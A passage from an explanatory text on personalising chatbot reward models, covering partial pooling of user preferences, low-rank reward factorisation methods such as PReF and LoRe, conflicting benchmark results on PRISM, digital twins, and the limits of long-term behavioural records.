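The delay in this experiment was also very short. Participants found out about the television within the same session, and the experimenters had told them what to want. A student who asks a chatbot whether to take a research degree may need ten years to find out whether the advice was good. Simulating those years would rely on records of other people's careers, as the surrogate index does, and on a guess about what the student hopes to get from the degree. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer, more complicated chains of consequences will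 need more than a simple simulation. If the developer waits for the real outcome instead, the student's values may have changed by the time they judge the advice.

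## Estimating one person's preferences with help from everyone else's

A reward model trained on everybody's votes doesn't capture how one user differs from the rest, but one user usually casts too few votes to train a separate model well. Partial pooling is a compromise that estimates one person's preferences as a weighted average of their own record and the population mean.

Suppose a developer wants to know how long each user likes summaries to be. Users' true preferences vary around a population mean $\mu$ with variance $\tau^2$. A user's requests also vary from one day to the next, which adds noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If the average of a user's $n$ requests is $\bar y$, the estimate is

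$$\hat\theta = w\,\bar y+(1-w)\,\mu .$$

Its mean squared error across users is $w^2\sigma^2/n+(1-w)^2\tau^2$. The first term comes from noise in the person's record, and the second from treating an unusual person as average. The sum is smallest when

$$w=\frac{n}{n+\sigma^2/\tau^2}.$$

Here are the results when the noise variance is four times the variance between people. The errors are mean squared errors, in units of $\tau^2$.

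| Requests per user | Weight on own record | Error using the population mean | Error using own record | Error with partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

If each user has made only one request, a developer who relied entirely on that request would do four times worse than one who ignored it. Partial pooling, which combines a user's own requests with data from other users, does better than both approaches at every record length.

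Mixing a user's own requests with the population mean gives the best estimate on average, but not for everyone. If the population mean is 100 words and a user wants 150, the expected estimate is 110 words after one request, 121 after three and 142 after twenty. If preferences follow a bell curve, about 1.4% of people are far enough from the mean that their own single request would be a better guide than the mixture.

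The developer also has to know the ratio of the two variances. As with the women's work histories, with only one observation per person, the developer can estimate only the sum of the variances. If the ratio were one to four rather than four to one, a single request should get a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.2.

The same formula applies to the beta-logistic model of women's employment when $a=b$, with $2a$ replacing the variance ratio. One year of a woman's record should get a weight of 0.83 if $a=0.1$, but only 0.05 if $a=10$.

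Background information can also help, because the developer can pull each estimate towards the average for people with similar backgrounds. If background explains half of the lasting differences, the error after one request falls from 0.80 to 0.44. After twenty requests it falls only from 0.17 to 0.14, so background is most useful when records are short.

### From measurements to choices

Choices need a slightly different calculation, because a choice reveals which option someone preferred and not by how much. In *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit* (2001), Revelt and Train studied how households choose an electricity supplier. They first estimated the distribution of tastes $g(\beta)$ in the population, then combined it with each customer's own choices:

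$$P(\beta\mid\text{choices})\;\propto\;P(\text{choices}\mid\beta)\,g(\beta).$$

Using a customer's own choices considerably improved predictions of what that customer would do in new situations. Marketing researchers mostly do this with hierarchical Bayes models, which estimate the population's preferences and each individual's together. Huber and Train (2000), in *On the Similarity of Classical and Bayesian Estimates of Individual Mean Partworths*, found that classical and Bayesian methods give similar estimates of individual preferences.

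The three types of user who disagreed about summaries show how the formula works. Type A values long summaries over medium ones by 3, and types B and C value medium over long by 1. Suppose an analyst knows this and watches one user choose between medium and long:

| Votes seen | Chance that the user is type A | Estimated value of medium minus long |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | −0.33 |
| One, for long | 64% | −1.56 |
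| Three, all for long | 96% | −2.83 |

Three votes are nearly enough to estimate a person's preferences here, because the analyst knows in advance that there are only three kinds of people. After one vote, the estimate is still a mix of the three kinds and matches nobody's preferences.

Real tastes vary more smoothly. Train (2012), in *Individual-Level Parameters*, explored this case with simulated customers whose true tastes he had set. After one choice, the individual estimates stay close to the population mean. They move towards the true tastes as choices accumulate, but a noticeable error remains even after ten.

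### A few shared dimensions

A chatbot's reward model has far more parameters than a model of electricity contracts. According to Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, training one separately for each user would typically take thousands of votes per person. Their method, PReF, needs 10 to 20. It assumes that people judge answers on the same few dimensions and differ only in how much each dimension matters to them:

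$$r_i(x,y)=\sum_{j=1}^{J}\lambda_{ij}\,\phi_j(x,y).$$

Here $\phi_j(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to question $x$ on dimension $j$, and $\lambda_{ij}$ is the weight user $i$ gives to that dimension. Votes follow the Bradley-Terry model as before, but with a separate reward function for each user.

This is a low-rank model, because it replaces one large table with two narrow ones. A table of 1,000 users' rewards for 10,000 answers has ten million entries. A model with six dimensions can fill in that table using 6,000 weights (six per user) and 60,000 scores (six per answer).

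The program first learns the dimensions and the weights together from many users' votes. For a new user, it keeps the dimensions fixed and estimates only the weights, which are six numbers instead of millions. PReF also penalises large weights, which pulls them towards zero when the user has cast few votes. This is a form of partial pooling, with zero in place of the population mean.

The dimensions have no fixed meaning, because a program can mix them together, adjust everyone's weights to compensate, and get exactly the same rewards. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 describe some of the dimensions PReF had learned, and the labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness".

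*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same model but requires each user's weights to be positive and add up to one. Variational preference learning, introduced in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024), is more flexible. A neural network turns a few of the user's votes into a short list of hidden numbers and an estimate of how uncertain those numbers are. A second network calculates the reward from the answer and the hidden numbers, and the reward need not be a weighted sum.

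A few dimensions may be enough. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) had GPT-4o suggest reasons for 18,319 votes on chatbot answers. This produced 4,469 different preferences, and 21 categories covered more than 89% of them. The most common categories were clarity, thoroughness and accuracy.

This supports the idea only in part. The analysis used votes from a pooled data set and did not follow individuals, so it shows that people give similar kinds of reasons but not that a few numbers describe each person. The researchers also dropped any category that appeared in less than 1% of the data, though a rare preference may matter a great deal to the few people who have it. The common categories concern the quality of an answer, regardless of what the user hoped to achieve with it.

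### What a handful of answers adds

The next table compares personalised models with a single shared model. The percentages show how often each model correctly predicted which of two answers a new user preferred.

| Method and data | Votes from each new user | Personalised | Shared | New users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational, two types | 2–8 | 74.8% | 49.8% | Simulated |
| Variational, four types | 2–8 | 61.5% | 53.5% | Simulated |
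| LoRe, summaries | 50 | 66.7% | 64.3% | 20 real annotators |
| LoRe, chatbot answers (PRISM) | About 4 | 71.0% | 61.0% | 643 real people |

The first row looks the most impressive partly because Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which all the simulated users agreed, and a shared model can hardly do better than chance on the rest. Their method still worked when they reversed a quarter of a user's votes, but it did no better than the shared model when they reversed half.

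On the summaries, LoRe led the shared model by 6.2 points with 100 votes from each training user. With 150 votes from each, the lead shrank to 2.4 points, mostly because the shared model had improved.

Choosing questions carefully can reduce the number of votes needed from a user. PReF shows the user the pair of answers for which the weights still consistent with their earlier votes give the most different predictions. In tests with largely simulated preferences, 15 questions chosen this way worked better than 40 random ones.

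Shenfeld and colleagues also tried PReF on 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of answers. The program used the first 15 comparisons to learn the volunteer's weights, though the volunteers didn't know this. In the last 15, one answer was GPT-4o's default and the other was a version adapted to those weights. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

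The volunteers' preference for the adapted answers is encouraging, since the program had learned its dimensions entirely from simulated users. But those answers were compared with GPT-4o's default answers, not with answers adapted to a different volunteer, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from adapting to each person. If most of the volunteers liked shorter answers than GPT-4o normally gives, they might have preferred answers based on one set of weights for everyone just as often.

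### Why users have to differ

A low-rank model can learn a dimension only from people who care about it. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, turns this into a condition on the population of users. Suppose the program's scores for an answer contain an error $g$, which is a list with one entry for each dimension. The error changes user $i$'s estimated reward by $\lambda_i^\top g$. Averaged over users, the square of this change is

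$$\mathrm{E}\big[(\lambda_i^\top g)^2\big]=g^\top G\,g,\qquad G=\mathrm{E}\big[\lambda_i\lambda_i^\top\big].$$

If the matrix $G$ has full rank, every possible error changes somebody's reward and therefore leaves a mark in the votes. With two dimensions, detail and humour, and two users, it works like this:

| Weights of the two users (detail, humour) | Errors that no votes reveal |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (2, 0) | Any error about humour |
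| (1, 1) and (2, 2) | Scoring an answer too high on detail and equally too low on humour |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | None |

The users only have to reveal errors that could change which answer is best for somebody, so the condition does not strictly require full rank.

Kang considers a simple learner that keeps offering the answers it currently rates highest. If the condition holds, the total reward that users lose to wrong recommendations stays below a fixed limit, however long the learner runs. If the condition fails, the loss grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, for any learner in a broad class. For the proofs, Kang assumes that a fixed set of users vote by the softmax rule and that each user's best answer beats the second-best by at least some fixed margin.

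Because of that margin, the second result seems never to apply. An error that hardly shows in anyone's votes hardly changes anyone's rewards, so it cannot lift a second-best answer above the best one, and every user still gets the right recommendation. Combined with Kang's continuity and compactness assumptions, this means the condition always holds. Indeed, the theorem about learning from stored votes does not list user diversity among its assumptions. The simulations do not help settle the matter, because they used populations with varied tastes.

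Diversity among existing users matters much more for a newcomer. Suppose all existing users have weights like (1, 0) and (2, 0), and someone joins who loves humour. The program has never learned to score humour, and as long as it keeps the dimensions fixed, no number of votes from the newcomer will correct this. Someone with an unusual long-term goal could have the same problem if the goal makes them value something in an answer that doesn't affect anyone else's votes.

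### Two results from the same data

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) retested several of these methods in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* and got very different results. The clearest conflict is over PRISM, a collection of ratings by 1,500 people from 75 countries. Rezk and colleagues' main test used one choice from each of 139 new users, and they later repeated it with all the available choices. The table again shows how often each model predicted the user's preference.

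| | Bose and colleagues | Rezk and colleagues, one choice each | Rezk and colleagues, all choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 61.0% | 77.9% | 64.5% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 66.0% | 56.5% |
| Variational preference learning | 58.2% | 68.4% | 60.3% |
| PReF (modified version) | not tested | 74.3% | 62.7% |

With all the choices, the two teams' results differ by only 3.5 points for the shared models but by 14.5 points for LoRe. So the teams disagree mainly about how well personalisation works, rather than about the baseline. They divided the users differently and built their reward models on different language models, and either difference could have affected the results. Rezk and colleagues blame published code that did not reproduce its reported results, missing comparisons with shared models, and earlier tests that used data sets too different to compare.

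PRISM may also be a poor test because of how it was collected. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that its participants rated different answers. Two people's votes may therefore differ because of their tastes or just because they asked different questions. Shenfeld and colleagues call learning the dimensions from such data ill-posed, and they supplemented the data with simulated votes.

Rezk and colleagues did find a clear gain on summaries, where LoRe predicted 82.6% of new users' choices, compared with 73.7% for the shared model. Each new user had supplied 100 votes, compared with about 15 in PRISM, and the preferences were simple matters of style. This result fits partial pooling, which gives a person's own data little weight until there are enough of them.

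### Choosing an answer and writing one

A model that predicts someone's choices may still not help write text they would want. Rezk and colleagues tested this by having a language model write titles for researchers' abstracts and measuring how many words each title shared with the one the researcher had chosen.

The reward models made almost no difference to the score. The shared reward model picked the real title from two candidates 85% of the time and LoRe 66%, but with the largest language model both led to a score of 46.0, compared with 45.5 with no reward model or personal data. Showing that language model eight of the researcher's earlier examples, chosen for relevance, raised the score to 48.9. The examples did not help the smallest language model.

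Earlier studies often missed this problem because they used the same reward model to help write the text and to judge it. Titles written with the shared reward model's help beat unassisted ones 99.9% of the time when that same model judged them.

Part of the gain from examples may not be specific to the person. A physicist's earlier titles show what physics titles generally look like as well as what this physicist likes. Giving the model another physicist's titles would have separated the two effects, but the experiment did not include that comparison.

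Larger models do not reliably solve the problem. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best model tested, Gemini-3-Flash, was less than 76% accurate in each of the three subject areas. A reward model with 20 billion parameters did worse in all three than a version with 7 billion.

Learning from examples in the prompt also has a theoretical weakness. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) proved that a one-layer transformer, a simple version of the network behind chatbots, can keep making errors about a new person even with unlimited votes from them. The network averages the person's votes and can only rescale the result. Because votes understate strong preferences, as in the summary example, it will estimate a reward difference of 3 as only about twice a difference of 1.

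Sun and colleagues describe the limit as fundamental even for more expressive networks, but their proof covers only the simple network. The votes contain the missing information, because under the softmax rule each average vote corresponds to exactly one reward difference. A network that could reverse the rule would recover that information. Sun and colleagues propose recording how long people take to choose, because people usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. They report that this removes the error. But many vote collections lack response times, and a quick decision shows how strongly someone feels at that moment, which may have little to do with their plans.

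### Interviews and digital twins

Votes on chatbot answers are a narrow kind of evidence about a person. Park, Zou and colleagues collected much richer evidence for *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024) by interviewing 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered surveys in that person's place. The participants answered the same surveys twice, two weeks apart, to measure how consistent their own answers were.

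On the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, the model gave the same answer as the participant 69% of the time. Participants repeated their own earlier answers 81% of the time, so the model was 85% as accurate as the participants themselves. A model that knew only demographic facts, such as age, sex and race, was 71% as accurate. The two-hour interviews therefore closed about half the gap between the demographic model and the participants' own consistency. In economic games, where participants divided money or decided whether to trust someone, the interviews gave no clear advantage.

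The following year, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) reported much weaker results in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement*. A digital twin is a language model given a large amount of information about one person, here their answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Across 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, the correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they represented averaged about 0.2, so the twins accounted for roughly 4% (0.2 squared) of the variation between people.

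The detailed personal data helped predict how people differed from one another, but twins with the data were hardly better than twins without it at predicting a particular person's exact answers.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. A model can be accurate without using any information about the individual. If 70% of people answer yes to a question, predicting "yes" for everybody is right 70% of the time, but the prediction has no correlation with how individuals differ. The figure for demographics alone is therefore important in judging Park and colleagues' 85%. The interviews were also about participants' lives and opinions, topics close to those of the General Social Survey, while many of the 19 studies put people in situations that their earlier answers had not covered.

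These tests checked predictions about a vote, a title, a survey answer or a decision in an experiment, which researchers could observe at once or within weeks. None concerned long-term goals. Researchers can survey people about their aims, but correctly predicting an answer does not show that the person will act on it. The Tempo system came closer by inferring long-term strivings, but its participants judged the results after one week, so the study could not show whether they went on to pursue those goals.

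### How long a record has to last

Other people's data can help estimate one person's preferences even when a computer has collected thousands of observations of that person in a week. The formula for partial pooling would give a thousand observations nearly all the weight. This is too much, because the formula assumes that the noise in each observation is independent, and observations from the same week share that week's circumstances. For example, someone who is preparing a presentation that week will appear to have a strong preference for working on slides.

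Suppose that half of the noise in the first example comes from the week and half from the moment. The weights are then quite different:

| Record | Weight on own record |
|---|---|
| One observation | 0.20 |
| Twenty observations in one week | 0.32 |
| A million observations in one week | 0.33 |
| One observation in each of twenty weeks | 0.83 |

Twenty brief observations spread over five months are therefore far more useful than a complete record of seven days. For long-term goals, the shared circumstances may be a job, a course or an illness, which can last for years.

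Systems that could build such records already exist. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) describes one that records what a person does on a computer, mainly through screenshots. A language model turns these observations into statements about the user, each with a level of confidence, and revises them as more evidence arrives. From messages with a friend, for example, it can infer that the user is getting ready for a wedding. Because the system works across programs, it can connect a message, a search and a purchase, while separate companies would each have only one of the three.

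Tempo and the month-long study of phone use developed this approach further, but both were short and small. Neither could show whether a goal inferred in one year still explained what the person did in the next.

By late 2026, technology companies were also selling personal agents, programs that read email, browse the web and buy things through accounts the user connects. These could run for years, and they cover some of the events that Steinhardt and Evans expected online logs to miss. A student's inbox may contain the exam result and the internship offer as well as the course notes. An agent can also ask the student whether they want a job or a research career. If the student knows and is willing to answer, the agent may learn from one question what it couldn't learn from months of studying that would look the same either way.

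But an agent that acts for someone also changes the record of that person's choices. The user in the earlier example wants summaries of 150 words, while the population averages 100. After one request for 150 words, the agent estimates 110. It then handles the next nineteen summaries at 110 words each and logs them as the user's choices. The twenty entries average 112, and with a weight of 0.83 the new estimate is again 110. Twenty real requests would have raised it to about 142. The nineteen added entries taught the agent nothing about the user, but its calculated expected error has fallen from 0.80 to 0.17. To avoid this, the agent has to keep its own decisions separate from the user's, and count as its own any that the user accepted only because changing them was too much trouble.

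The record also misses much of a person's life. Agents can access only the accounts that people connect, and people may leave out the ones that matter most to them. Conversations at home, unwritten worries and careers that people ruled out without looking them up online leave little trace. A parent who gave up a plan to study medicine may have no messages about it. Even a record that was complete from now on would start in the middle of most adults' lives, and it would need many more years to show whether a 30-year-old's plan for retirement was a lasting goal.
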